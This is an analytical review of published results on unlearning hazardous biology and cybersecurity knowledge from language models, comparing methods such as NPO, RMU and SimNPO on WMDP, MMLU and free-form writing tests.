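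Another possible cause is how Diamant and colleagues chose their settings. For each method, they looked for the largest fall in WMDP accuracy with the least damage to MMLU accuracy. But random guessing can easily score 27% on WMDP-Bio, so a fall from 27% to 25% is no real progress. The RMU model of Fan and colleagues, which scores 27% on WMDP-Bio and 60% on MMLU, is far more useful than one that scores 25% and 40%. Either Diamant and colleagues didn't try a setting that gave similar results, or they gave up a lot of general knowledge for a meaningless drop in WMDP accuracy.

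The table shows the results for Zephyr and Llama. The last column shows what share of the original model's accuracy above chance unlearning removed, first on WMDP-Bio and then on MMLU. A good method would remove a large share on WMDP-Bio and a small share on MMLU.

| Model and study | Method | WMDP-Bio, before → after | MMLU, before → after | Margin lost, WMDP-Bio / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues | LLMU | 65.5 → 59.5 | 58.5 → 45.2 | 15% / 40% |
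| | CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 89% / 4% |
| Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues | NPO | 64.4 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 52.1 | 89% / 18% |
| | RMU | 64.4 → 29.9 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 88% / 3% |
| Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues | NPO | 65.9 → 25.3 | 58.7 → 42.3 | 99% / 49% |
| | SimNPO | 65.9 → 45.6 | 58.7 → 47.4 | 50% / 34% |
| | RMU | 65.9 → 31.7 | 58.7 → 57.6 | 84% / 3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues | NPO | 69.1 → 29.5 | 60.1 → 49.0 | 90% / 32% |
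| | SimNPO | 69.1 → 26.1 | 60.1 → 37.1 | 98% / 65% |
| | RMU | 69.1 → 25.0 | 60.1 → 40.2 | 100% / 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues | NPO | not printed → 28 | not printed → 46 | – |
| | RMU | not printed → 27 | not printed → 60 | – |

On Zephyr, the scrambling methods lost 3% to 4% of the MMLU margin, while NPO lost 18% in one study and 49% in another. The Llama results are less clear because RMU's MMLU loss varies widely between studies. The studies largely agree, however, that both NPO and RMU can make Llama fail the hazardous questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also found scores close to chance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 24.9% for NPO and 26.9% for RMU.

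SimNPO did poorly on both models. On Zephyr it removed only half of the WMDP-Bio margin over chance and a third of the MMLU margin. On Llama it brought WMDP-Bio to chance but lost 23 points on MMLU, twice as many as NPO. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, ranked SimNPO above NPO. But Diamant and colleagues chose a learning rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for SimNPO and 10⁻⁵ for NPO, so the extra damage may come from larger steps rather than from the loss.

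### Baselines in papers on new methods

Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with GA, NPO or SimNPO. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the older methods, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method.

*OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) proposes alternating between steps that raise the loss on the forget set and steps that repair performance on the retain set. In one of its main tests, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. The method reached a forget quality of 0.14, against 0.09 for NPO. SimNPO reached only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶, compared with about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the model before any unlearning, so by this measure SimNPO made the model less like a properly retrained one.

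SimNPO was designed to improve on NPO, so either it performs badly when others use it or this baseline had poor settings. RMU's results were also inconsistent. After the same 5% task, its general utility was 0.02 on Llama-2-7B but 0.59 on a smaller Llama 3.2 model. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri nevertheless write that methods like RMU preserve utility well. They also write that GA has higher forget quality than their own method on this task, although their table lists GA's forget quality as about 10⁻¹¹⁹. These discrepancies are a good reason to treat baseline results with caution, though they don't show how the methods rank on hazardous biology.

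A loss that weights each token separately could reduce MMLU accuracy less than NPO does if it spared ordinary words. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the weights in WGA and TNPO, two token-weighted variants of GA and NPO, pick out the important words. On TOFU answers in which earlier researchers had marked the words that carry the facts, the weights did no better than random guessing at separating those words from the rest. Many of the words with high WGA weights were structural ones that the model could predict almost with certainty.

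Koh and colleagues instead weight each token by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy separated the marked words better than any of the older weights they tested. It may work less well on virology papers, because entropy can be high both when the next word is a technical fact and when the author could have started the sentence in many different ways.

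### Why the published scores disagree

Differences in scoring account for some of the variation between studies. Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues tested the same downloaded RMU model, but the first team measured 29.9% on WMDP-Bio and 57.1% on MMLU, while the second measured 31.7% and 57.6%. Putting the questions into Zephyr's chat format also raised the WMDP-Bio score of Łucki and colleagues' NPO model from 29.7% to 32.1%. Differences of two or three points between studies are therefore weak evidence that the models differ, but scoring can't explain why one NPO version of Zephyr has 52.1% on MMLU and another has 42.3%.

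The NPO model that scored 52.1% was trained on questions, which plausibly does less harm than training on papers because the forget loss on a question covers only the answer, whereas the loss on a paper covers every word, including ordinary medical vocabulary. Consistent with this, NPO lost 6 points when Łucki and colleagues used it with questions and about 14 when Fan and colleagues used it with plain text. But the two teams also used different models and retain sets, and neither compared questions with plain text on the same model.

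Training on questions doesn't guarantee a low WMDP-Bio score either. For the refusal methods, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the forget set into question-and-answer pairs, following the approach of Łucki and colleagues. These methods left WMDP-Bio accuracy higher than the other families did, whereas refusal training with DPO had given Łucki and colleagues their lowest score. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Fan and colleagues used at most 500 forget examples per model, while Łucki and colleagues had about 10,000 questions and made two passes over their data for DPO.

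None of these studies isolates the effect of the learning rate by changing it alone. The learning rate can't fully explain the differences in their results, because NPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 6 points in the Zephyr experiment by Łucki and colleagues and by 11 in the Llama experiment by Diamant and colleagues, and both used a rate of 10⁻⁵.

Results can also depend on when training stops. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that LLMU and RMU performed very differently at different checkpoints (saved copies of the model), even with the same settings, and they note that saving the model more often might have changed their results. A researcher who tries many settings and checkpoints and keeps the best is therefore likely to report a better score than one who trains once. Doshi and Stickland also left out LLMU's forget loss because their data wasn't in question-and-answer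 format, so their LLMU differs from the one Li and colleagues tested.

The NPO-trained Zephyr model that scored 42.3% on MMLU may have started as a baseline for a rival method, SimNPO. Diamant and colleagues downloaded it from the same Hugging Face account as their SimNPO model. Fan and colleagues, who introduced SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails*, write that they found no public code for NPO on WMDP and adapted code for TOFU. That code was designed for short answers about invented authors, and the mechanism that slows NPO's updates works very differently on long passages. This doesn't prove that Fan and colleagues tuned NPO badly, but Łucki and colleagues did better with the same starting model.

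Li and colleagues likewise chose Wikitext as the retain set because it worked best for CUT, then used it for SCRUB too. But researchers don't always get poor results with other people's methods. Fan and colleagues, who didn't invent RMU, used it to reach 27% on WMDP-Bio and 60% on MMLU.

The retain loss is the explanation with the best support. The clearest evidence comes from Łucki and colleagues, whose pilot experiments with NPO collapsed without a retain loss, while the final version, which had one, lost only six points on MMLU. The weight on that loss does not predict the drop well by itself. They used 0.5, below the range of 1 to 5 that Fan and colleagues searched, and still lost fewer points. Their retain set may have helped, because it included biology questions and chat conversations rather than only Wikipedia articles. NPO still reached 29.5% with harmless biology in its retain set,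 so the relearning that led Li and colleagues to prefer Wikitext may not affect every method.

Changing the retain weight doesn't seem to close SimNPO's gap with RMU. Fan and colleagues tried a range of retain weights for both methods and plotted forgetting against general ability, averaging multiple-choice and free-form tests. SimNPO reached nearly complete forgetting more quickly but lost more general ability. Among models that kept reasonable general ability, those trained with RMU had forgotten more.

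The kind of retain loss may matter more than its weight. NPO and SimNPO usually use ordinary training on the retain set, whereas RMU penalizes changes to the model's activations on that set. Most comparisons of these methods therefore change both the forget loss and the retain loss, so some of RMU's advantage could come from how it protects general knowledge rather than how it removes hazardous knowledge.

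*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) combined SimNPO with two other retain losses: KL, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions, and MSE, which penalizes the squared difference from the original model. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, SimNPO's WMDP accuracy was 26.8% with KL and 27.1% with MSE, and its MMLU accuracy was 55.9% with both. RMU scored 28.7% on WMDP and 57.0% on MMLU. SimNPO's MMLU accuracy was therefore only about one point below RMU's, and far better than that of either SimNPO model in the table.

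SimNPO's accuracy on MMLU fell to between 29% and 33%, not far above guessing, when the researchers perturbed the questions with short sequences of words. RMU's accuracy also fell, but stayed between 42% and 53%.

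## Biosecurity compared with cybersecurity, and damage to adjacent subjects

Most of the scores so far come from the biology questions. On cybersecurity, NPO removes a smaller share of the model's knowledge than it does on biology, and RMU clearly outperforms it. A good score is also harder to define, because some of the cybersecurity questions cover ordinary computing.

### A smaller gap to close

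Łucki and colleagues measured the original Zephyr-7B's accuracy at 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 42.6% on WMDP-Cyber. Random guessing would score 25%, which leaves 39.4 points of accuracy to remove in biology but only 17.6 in cybersecurity. They put their cybersecurity results in an appendix for this reason, calling them "more volatile".

WMDP-Cyber has more questions, so chance affects its scores slightly less. A model that guesses on all 1,987 of them scores within about 1.9 points of 25% in 95% of cases, compared with 2.4 points for the 1,273 biology questions. But this margin is a larger share of the gap for cybersecurity (11%) than for biology (6%).

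Li and colleagues found that Yi-34B scored 11 points higher than Zephyr on biology but only 3 points higher on cybersecurity. This may be because many of the cybersecurity questions require reasoning about source code, machine instructions or network packets, which the small open models of 2023 did badly. Starting scores on cybersecurity aren't always low, though. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports 58% on WMDP-Cyber for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, using a slightly different scoring method.

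The ranking of unlearning methods can reverse between subjects. In the first WMDP experiments, SCRUB removed half of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on biology and a quarter on cybersecurity, while SSD did the opposite. LLMU, the baseline built on gradient ascent, removed 15% on biology and 26% on cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity accuracy after unlearning was 38.2%, compared with 24.9% for CUT.

### NPO stops short of chance

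Three studies have used NPO to unlearn cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B. The last column shows how much of the original above-chance accuracy each method removed.

| Study | Method | WMDP-Cyber, before → after | MMLU, before → after | Margin lost, WMDP-Cyber / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | NPO | 42.6 → 32.7 | 58.1 → 55.2 | 56% / 9% |
| | RMU | 42.6 → 27.7 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 85% / 3% |
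| Pal and colleagues | NPO | 44.5 → 31.8 | 58.5 → 56.8 | 65% / 5% |
| | RMU | 44.5 → 26.4 | 58.5 → 57.9 | 93% / 2% |
| Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | GradDiff | 44.0 → 26.2 | 58.1 → 48.6 | 94% / 29% |
| | NPO | 44.0 → 33.1 | 58.1 → 53.1 | 57% / 15% |
| | SimNPO | 44.0 → 28.9 | 58.1 → 52.6 | 79% / 17% |

NPO removed less knowledge on cybersecurity than on biology, but it also did less damage. On cybersecurity, it finished between 31.8% and 33.1% every time. On biology, Pal and colleagues used NPO to reach 25.9%, lower than the 30.5% they got with RMU. Their NPO model lost 6.3 points on MMLU when it unlearned biology and 1.7 when it unlearned cybersecurity.

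Poor training text may be part of the reason. Łucki and colleagues describe the cybersecurity documents as scraped GitHub pages of often doubtful quality. Easley and Farquhar found that many contain at most three useful sentences, surrounded by text from the site's menus and buttons. NPO weakens its updates as a document becomes less likely under the model, so the updates can shrink once the menu text has become unlikely, even if the probability of the useful sentences has barely changed. GradDiff doesn't weaken its updates this way, and its score came much closer to chance. But poor text can't be the whole explanation, because Łucki and colleagues trained on short questions, where NPO's updates hardly weaken, and their NPO model stopped at about the same score.

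Tang and Khanna also tested an extra loss term that they call contrastive regularization. It trains the model to form similar internal representations of two slightly altered versions of the same forget text, and to make these different from its representations of the retain texts. This is meant to let the main unlearning loss change the forget representations with less effect on the retain representations.

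The added term raised MMLU accuracy most for GradDiff, from 48.6% to 53.0%, while WMDP-Cyber accuracy barely changed, from 26.2% to 26.8%. This roughly halved GradDiff's loss of general knowledge, but RMU lost only about one point. With SimNPO, the term lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 26.0% and also slightly lowered MMLU accuracy. With NPO, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 33.1% to 31.8%, a difference of 26 questions. Tang and Khanna also halved the default retain weight for that run, so the added term may not have caused the drop.

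The methods are ranked by the harmonic mean of forgetting and MMLU accuracy, which isn't a very good guide. A model that answered both tests at random would score 0.40, while NPO scores 0.55. GradDiff scores 0.64, even though it lost almost twice as much MMLU accuracy as NPO.

### A GradDiff baseline that removed almost nothing

Easley and Farquhar got a very different result from the same type of training. Their baseline "GD" is gradient difference (GradDiff), not gradient descent. They compared it with RMU and their own method, LIRA, which changes how the model represents an instruction. For unlearning, LIRA trains the model's middle layers until a classifier can no longer distinguish hazardous requests from harmless ones.

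On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell by 21.2 points with LIRA, 24.0 with RMU and 1.1 with GradDiff. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 22.2, 18.7 and 1.4 points, respectively.

The training data and the stopping rule probably explain much of the contrast with Tang and Khanna. Easley and Farquhar had a language model turn the documents into questions with written answers, and trained on those. They stopped a GradDiff run once the model's loss on harmless computing answers passed 3.0, the point at which its writing was no longer fully coherent. By then, Gemma's loss on hazardous answers had risen by 35.5 nats per token, which made the wording of those answers extremely improbable, but it still chose the right letter on multiple-choice questions almost as often as before.

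GradDiff may still work on these models despite this result. Easley and Farquhar were testing it as a rival to their own method, and such a large rise in loss suggests that gradient ascent had diverged. However, they did search over the learning rate and the weight on the forget loss rather than relying on a single setting.

### Some of the questions are harmless

Easley and Farquhar also read a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. Anyone who has taken an introductory Linux course could answer, for example, the questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which program compresses files.

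A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still get such questions right about as often as before. Easley and Farquhar assume 25% accuracy on the 108 dangerous questions and Gemma's original 58% on the other 20:

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

They consider this a conservative lower bound, because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If Gemma answered all 20 correctly, the ideal score would be about 37%. The same calculation for Zephyr, which starts at 44%, gives a range of about 28% to 37%.

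Given these ranges, models that score near 25% have probably lost some ordinary computing knowledge as well as hazardous knowledge. They include Tang and Khanna's GradDiff model (26.2%), the CUT model (24.9%) and Pal and colleagues' RMU model (26.4%). NPO's scores of 32% to 33%, which looked like incomplete unlearning, fall inside the range. But a total score doesn't show which questions the model got right, so NPO could have left hazardous knowledge intact and removed harmless knowledge. To find out, someone would have to label each question as hazardous or harmless and score the two groups separately.

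The floor is uncertain. With a sample of 128, the true share of harmless questions could be between about 10% and 23%, and other readers might classify the questions differently. Easley and Farquhar also had some reason to prefer a higher target, because they ran LIRA on Gemma until its accuracy fell below 38%, and it finished at 37%, the top of their range. Still, some of the questions, such as those about file permissions, are hard to count as weapons knowledge.

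### Spillover from one subject to the other

Łucki and colleagues trained separate models to unlearn each subject, then tested each model on all three parts of WMDP. DPO is their refusal-training baseline.

| Zephyr-7B model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 42.6 | – | 58.1 |
| NPO on biology | 29.7 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 52.0 |
| NPO on cybersecurity | 62.0 | 32.2 | 41.1 | 55.3 |
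| DPO on biology | 27.6 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 49.2 |
| DPO on cybersecurity | 57.0 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 54.7 |

Unlearning biology with NPO removed 32% of the above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity, while unlearning cybersecurity removed only 6% of the above-chance accuracy on biology. General damage explains some of the loss on cybersecurity but not all of it, since unlearning biology removed only 18% of the above-chance accuracy on MMLU.

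The difference between the two directions depends heavily on the prompt. When Łucki and colleagues put the questions into Zephyr's chat format, unlearning biology removed 17% of the cybersecurity margin and unlearning cybersecurity removed 12% of the biology margin. It is safer to conclude that NPO spills over in both directions than that unlearning biology is especially indiscriminate.

The DPO model that learned to refuse biology questions scored 33.5% on cybersecurity, about the same as the one that learned to refuse cybersecurity questions. It also scored 28.6% on chemistry, close to guessing, although it wasn't trained on any chemistry. Biology papers teach very little about hacking, so this model probably learned to avoid the right letter on questions that sound hazardous. The NPO models were trained on the same style of question and may have learned some of this too, so a drop on WMDP-Cyber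 is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge of cybersecurity.

### How little of the forget set is needed

If unlearning responds to broad features of a subject, a few documents should be enough to trigger it. Pal and colleagues tested this by training Zephyr-7B on random fractions of the forget set, with more passes over the smaller samples. The table shows WMDP accuracy, with the standard deviation over five random samples.

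| Share of forget set | NPO, biology | NPO, cybersecurity | RMU, biology | RMU, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 44.5 | 64.7 | 44.5 |
| 5% | 27.5 ± 1.2 | 32.8 ± 4.2 | 28.0 ± 1.8 | 26.7 ± 0.8 |
| 10% | 25.5 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 2.7 | 27.6 ± 1.3 | 26.0 ± 0.7 |
| All | 25.9 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 26.4 |

RMU worked with only 1% of the documents, or about six biology papers, if training repeated them more than 70 times. NPO needed about 5%.

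NPO's results on cybersecurity varied far more than the others. Their standard deviation of 4.2 points is a third of the drop NPO achieved on that subject, while on biology the standard deviation is only 3% of the drop. RMU's results on cybersecurity were steady, so a small starting gap can't alone explain the variation. NPO's results seem to depend heavily on which documents it happens to receive, as one might expect if only some of them contain anything useful.

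Choosing the documents more carefully brought little consistent benefit. The best result came from applying NPO to the 5% of biology papers that produced the largest gradients. It gave 24.8% on WMDP-Bio and 56.6% on MMLU, well above the 52.2% on MMLU with the full set. But this is an average of only two runs, and selecting 10% of the papers the same way gave 28.5% on WMDP-Bio and 52.4% on MMLU.

Pal and colleagues suspect that so few documents suffice because of the keywords they contain. Their experiment with keywords alone reproduced most of the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy, but it covered only RMU. NPO may respond differently, because its loss depends on how likely each word is after the words before it, and a list of keywords contains no normal sentences.

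Independent evidence supports the keyword explanation for RMU. Łucki and colleagues found that, after RMU, certain words in a prompt abruptly distort the model's activations for every token that follows, whatever the rest of the prompt is about.

Pal and colleagues also point to similarity between the forget documents, and expect that a more varied set would require more of them.

### Virology, computer security and the people who need them

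Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved Zephyr's MMLU scores in college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered them in virology and computer security. The virology and computer security questions are introductory, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT removes too much. RMU uses the same Wikipedia retain set and the same type of retain loss, so there is little reason to expect it to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge more precisely.

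The three studies that used NPO on cybersecurity report only its overall MMLU score, so they don't show whether NPO does more or less damage to these adjacent subjects. About ten of MMLU's 57 subjects concern biology or medicine. Each of those ten would have to lose about 35 points to account alone for the six-point drop in the average that Łucki and colleagues measured, and that would bring most of them down to roughly chance. Unlearning biology with NPO therefore probably harmed unrelated subjects too.

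Easley and Farquhar came closer to a direct test for GradDiff by measuring the loss on harmless computing answers. On Gemma, this loss rose by 1.9 nats per token, which means that a typical token in a correct answer became about one seventh as likely. MMLU accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the same experiment, so checking MMLU alone would have missed the damage.

Easley and Farquhar chose this test because unlearning is most likely to damage harmless knowledge close to the removed subject, and they consider the choice reasonable for many uses of unlearning. They add that few people would remove a model's knowledge of hacking if doing so made the model worse at computing in general.

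Even perfectly targeted unlearning would remove knowledge that defenders need, because attackers use much of the same knowledge. Li and colleagues tried to limit this by writing questions mainly about offense and leaving out defensive topics such as biosafety procedures. But the cybersecurity questions cover tools like Metasploit, which security staff use to break into their own company's systems to find weaknesses. The biology questions include the engineering of viral vectors, which researchers also use to deliver gene therapy. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They propose giving approved users the complete model, which is practical for a company that keeps its weights private, but a developer who publishes only an unlearned model cannot make that exception.

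## What unlearned models can still write and reason through

A model doesn't have to write anything for the WMDP and MMLU exams, because a program takes its answer from the scores it assigns to the four answer letters. Several teams have also had unlearned models write their own answers. On these free-response tests, likelihood-lowering methods usually damage models much more than RMU does, including some models that still do well on MMLU.

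### The first warning

Li and colleagues tested their unlearned models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a stronger model grades from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 before unlearning and 1.00 after LLMU, the baseline built on gradient ascent. It scored 5.48 after SSD, 7.09 after SCRUB and 7.20 after CUT.

The LLMU model's loss of conversational ability barely showed on MMLU, where it scored 45.2%, slightly more than the SSD model, which could hold a passable conversation. LLMU ran without its usual stopping rule, so gradient ascent may not always damage a model as badly as this MT-Bench score indicates. CUT also had side effects, lowering the larger Yi-34B's MT-Bench score from 7.65 to 7.11.

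### Writing out the answer

Fan and colleagues added free answers to their comparison of twelve methods. They measured hazardous knowledge with an *entailment score*, which they computed in four steps:

1. The prompt contains two examples of the required format, such as "C. tiger", followed by a WMDP-Bio question and its four options.
2. The unlearned model writes an answer.
3. A separate classifier compares this answer with the correct one and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
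4. The score is the share of written answers that imply the correct one.

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.70. The score fell to 0.16 after RMU, 0.03 after GradDiff, 0.02 after NPO and 0.00 after SimNPO.

A lower score indicates better forgetting only down to about 0.25, which is what a model that wrote clearly but knew nothing would score by guessing among the four options in the prompt. Fan and colleagues treat a lower score as better even below that point. All four unlearned models scored below 0.25, which suggests that they often failed to write any of the options. If nonsense never counts as correct and the usable answers are random guesses, RMU's score implies that about 64% of its answers were usable, compared with 8% for NPO.

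One of their examples, a question about the risks of synthesizing RNA viruses, illustrates the difference. The original model chose the correct answer, B. The NPO and RMU models both chose D when judged by the scores they gave each answer letter. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the fragment "@nate", while the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither reply is useful, but the RMU model's reply consists of English words in a plausible order.

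A different test of free writing showed more forgetting with RMU than with NPO, the reverse of the entailment result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) uses the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it. A lower ratio means the text is harder to extract. NPO lowered the ratio on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but RMU lowered it more. On chemistry, which neither method had targeted, the RMU model stayed close to the original, while the NPO models tended to get worse. NPO's near-zero entailment score is therefore weak evidence that it removes more knowledge than RMU.

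### Why the same exam score can hide different models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored almost the same on WMDP-Bio after unlearning with NPO (28%) as with RMU (27%), but the two unlearned models' written answers were very different. To find out why, Fan and colleagues looked at the models' *logits*, the raw scores that are converted into token probabilities.

The multiple-choice program uses only the logits for A, B, C and D. When the model writes, more than 100,000 other tokens are also candidates. The logits below are invented but follow the pattern Fan and colleagues found.

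| Next token | Original | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 0.2 | 18 |
| B (correct) | 22 | 0.1 | 17 |
| C | 16 | 0.2 | 17 |
| D | 17 | 0.3 | 19 |
| Best token that isn't a letter | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Multiple-choice answer | B | D | D |
| What the model is likely to write | B | a malformed token | an ordinary word, or D |

The program marks both unlearned models wrong for choosing D, but they are not equally likely to write it. The probability ratio of two tokens is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. In the RMU column, D is one point below the most likely other token, so it is about 37% as likely. In the NPO column, D is 29.7 points below and less than a trillionth as likely, so that model would practically never write an answer letter.

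A token's probability depends on the gaps between its logit and the others, since adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the NPO model, the answer letters' logits were close to zero, while the highest logits belonged to meaningless tokens and were much higher than in the original or RMU model. NPO therefore lowered accuracy by making all the answer letters unlikely compared with other tokens, while RMU lowered it by changing which letter ranked first.

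When a model's four answer letters are almost tied, a slight bias toward one letter can decide every answer. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues report a GradDiff model with 24% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. When they moved the correct answers from A to D, its accuracy fell to 0%, because the model had been answering A to every question. A score far below 25% can therefore come from a fixed bias toward one letter, not only from hidden knowledge of the right answer.

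*Leak@k* (2025) added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option on WMDP-Bio and ranked the options by the probability of their text instead of their letter. The original model chose the fifth option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The NPO model probably ranked the apology highest because training had made the biological wording of the other options unlikely, not because it had learned to refuse sensibly. When it wrote freely, it often produced gibberish.

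*Leak@k* also describes an answer in which the NPO model wrote "/*****/", and interprets the symbols as a mask over sensitive information. This is doubtful, because Liao and colleagues' GradDiff model wrote the same kind of symbols both when asked about a protein in the vaccinia virus and when asked when the State of Israel was established. Damaged models seem to produce these symbols whether or not the question involves sensitive information.

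### Arithmetic and instructions

Fan and colleagues also tested free-form writing on harmless tasks. They used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several written steps, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit.

| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning biology | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.90 | 0.45 |

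Both models did well on MMLU, scoring only four points apart, but the NPO model solved almost none of the arithmetic problems. It lost this ability without completely forgetting the hazardous biology, since its WMDP-Bio accuracy was still 36%, well above chance.

The table has no scores for the original Qwen model, so it doesn't show how much either method lowered performance. RMU can't have lowered the GSM8K score by more than 10 points, since the maximum is 1.00. It could have lowered the IFEval score by far more, so the score of 0.45 doesn't show that RMU leaves instruction following intact.

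A long answer gives a damaged model many chances to go wrong. If each token had a 1% chance of derailing the text, a one-token answer would stay on track 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution only about 13%. A small change in the probabilities can therefore ruin a model's GSM8K score while hardly affecting its MMLU score. IFEval may be easier to score on, because even nonsense can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas. That could be why the NPO model still scored 0.14 on it.

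The pattern was similar on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO did much worse than RMU on the average of GSM8K and IFEval, which Fan and colleagues attribute to over-forgetting. But scrambling representations doesn't guarantee good writing, since TAR, a relative of RMU with added training to resist tampering, also did markedly worse than RMU on these tests.

### Answers graded by another model

Liao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-reasoner, grade the free-form answers of unlearned Zephyr-7B models on six scales from 0 to 10. Three scales apply to answers to hazardous questions from WMDP. "Relevance", despite its name, is meant to reward answers that avoid the hazardous content, "rejection" rewards a clear refusal, and "helpfulness" rewards offering a safe alternative. The other three scales, readability, specificity and logic, apply to answers to MMLU questions.

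The researchers were also promoting their own method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU). It trains a model to reason about whether a question is off limits and, if it is, to refuse and suggest another topic. TRU combines this training with a small amount of GradDiff.

| Method | Subject unlearned | Relevance / rejection / helpfulness | Readability / specificity / logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.86 / 0.04 / 0.19 | 5.53 / 3.45 / 3.64 |
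| GA | Biology | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| | Cybersecurity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Biology | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| | Cybersecurity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | Biology | 0.17 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.71 / 0.88 / 0.69 |
| | Cybersecurity | 1.18 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| RMU | Biology | 2.89 / 2.89 / 0.01 | 7.15 / 6.42 / 5.86 |
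| | Cybersecurity | 0.49 / 0.04 / 0.05 | 4.02 / 3.57 / 3.11 |
| TRU | Biology | 6.72 / 6.56 / 7.75 | 7.13 / 2.56 / 2.88 |
| | Cybersecurity | 7.19 / 8.81 / 9.17 | 6.46 / 2.60 / 2.67 |

The first three scales are a poor measure of forgetting. The GA model's strings of symbols contain no information about viruses, so it should have scored well on relevance. It scored 0.00, lower than the original model, which had forgotten nothing. The judge seems to have rewarded polite refusals, which only some methods aim to produce and which TRU trains models to give throughout. DeepSeek-reasoner also wrote the refusals used to train TRU models. Liao and colleagues checked for favoritism with another judge, Qwen3-plus, and TRU's average scores changed by less than half a point. But they ran that check on TOFU rather than WMDP, and it didn't change what the scales reward.

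The scales for general answers are more informative, and TRU doesn't do especially well on them. RMU scored higher than TRU for specificity and logic on both subjects. GA and GradDiff destroyed the model's ability to write, and NPO nearly did. Small differences in score mean little, however. The RMU model for biology scored above the original on all three scales, although unlearning is unlikely to have improved its writing. The two RMU rows have the same MMLU accuracy, 57.1%, yet their readability scores differ by three points. If both rows describe the same model, the grading is very noisy.

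A bigger problem with the NPO scores is that Liao and colleagues ran NPO with the default settings of a public software library, which evidently ruined the model. Their NPO model for biology had an MMLU accuracy of 23%, which is chance, while Łucki and colleagues used NPO on the same starting model and kept 52%. The low grades confirm that a collapsed model can't write, but they don't show how a well-tuned NPO model would do.

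### Ordinary questions that break a model

Developers can't tell from average scores which questions an unlearned model will fail. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) collects harmless prompts on which the original model's answer scored at least 7 and the unlearned model's scored 1. A model trained with GA and a penalty on changed predictions answered a question about edible mushrooms by repeating "here". One trained with NPO and a retain loss answered a question about catching butterflies with a loop of numbers and the letter P. The RMU example was a question about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences, which is much closer to the removed subject.

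These failures were selected, so they don't show how often each model breaks. They fit other evidence that methods that lower likelihood damage writing on unrelated topics, while RMU's damage is closer to the forget set. But RMU can also damage answers to harmless questions. In an example from Liao and colleagues, an RMU model produced gibberish when asked which direction an abducted foot moves, a basic anatomy question with no connection to weapons.

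The damage can also depend on the language of the question. Liao and colleagues asked their NPO model about a type of bacterial secretion system and got meaningless symbols. When they asked the same question in Spanish, the model wrote a fluent but irrelevant story about a woman's surgery. They count this as a leak of the removed knowledge, although the story doesn't answer the question. The story suggests that the model could still write and that the English wording had triggered the breakdown.

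### How much of the damage comes from the objective

GA and NPO lower the probability of a text without specifying what the model should write instead, so some damage to open-ended writing is unsurprising. Refusal training with DPO does specify a replacement, and Fan and colleagues found that it kept Llama's GSM8K and IFEval scores comparable to the original model's. A replacement isn't enough by itself, though, since IDK+AP, which also trains a model to refuse hazardous questions, did much more harm to general ability. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a loss that pushes too hard towards refusals, and they reduced the harm by training with DPO first.

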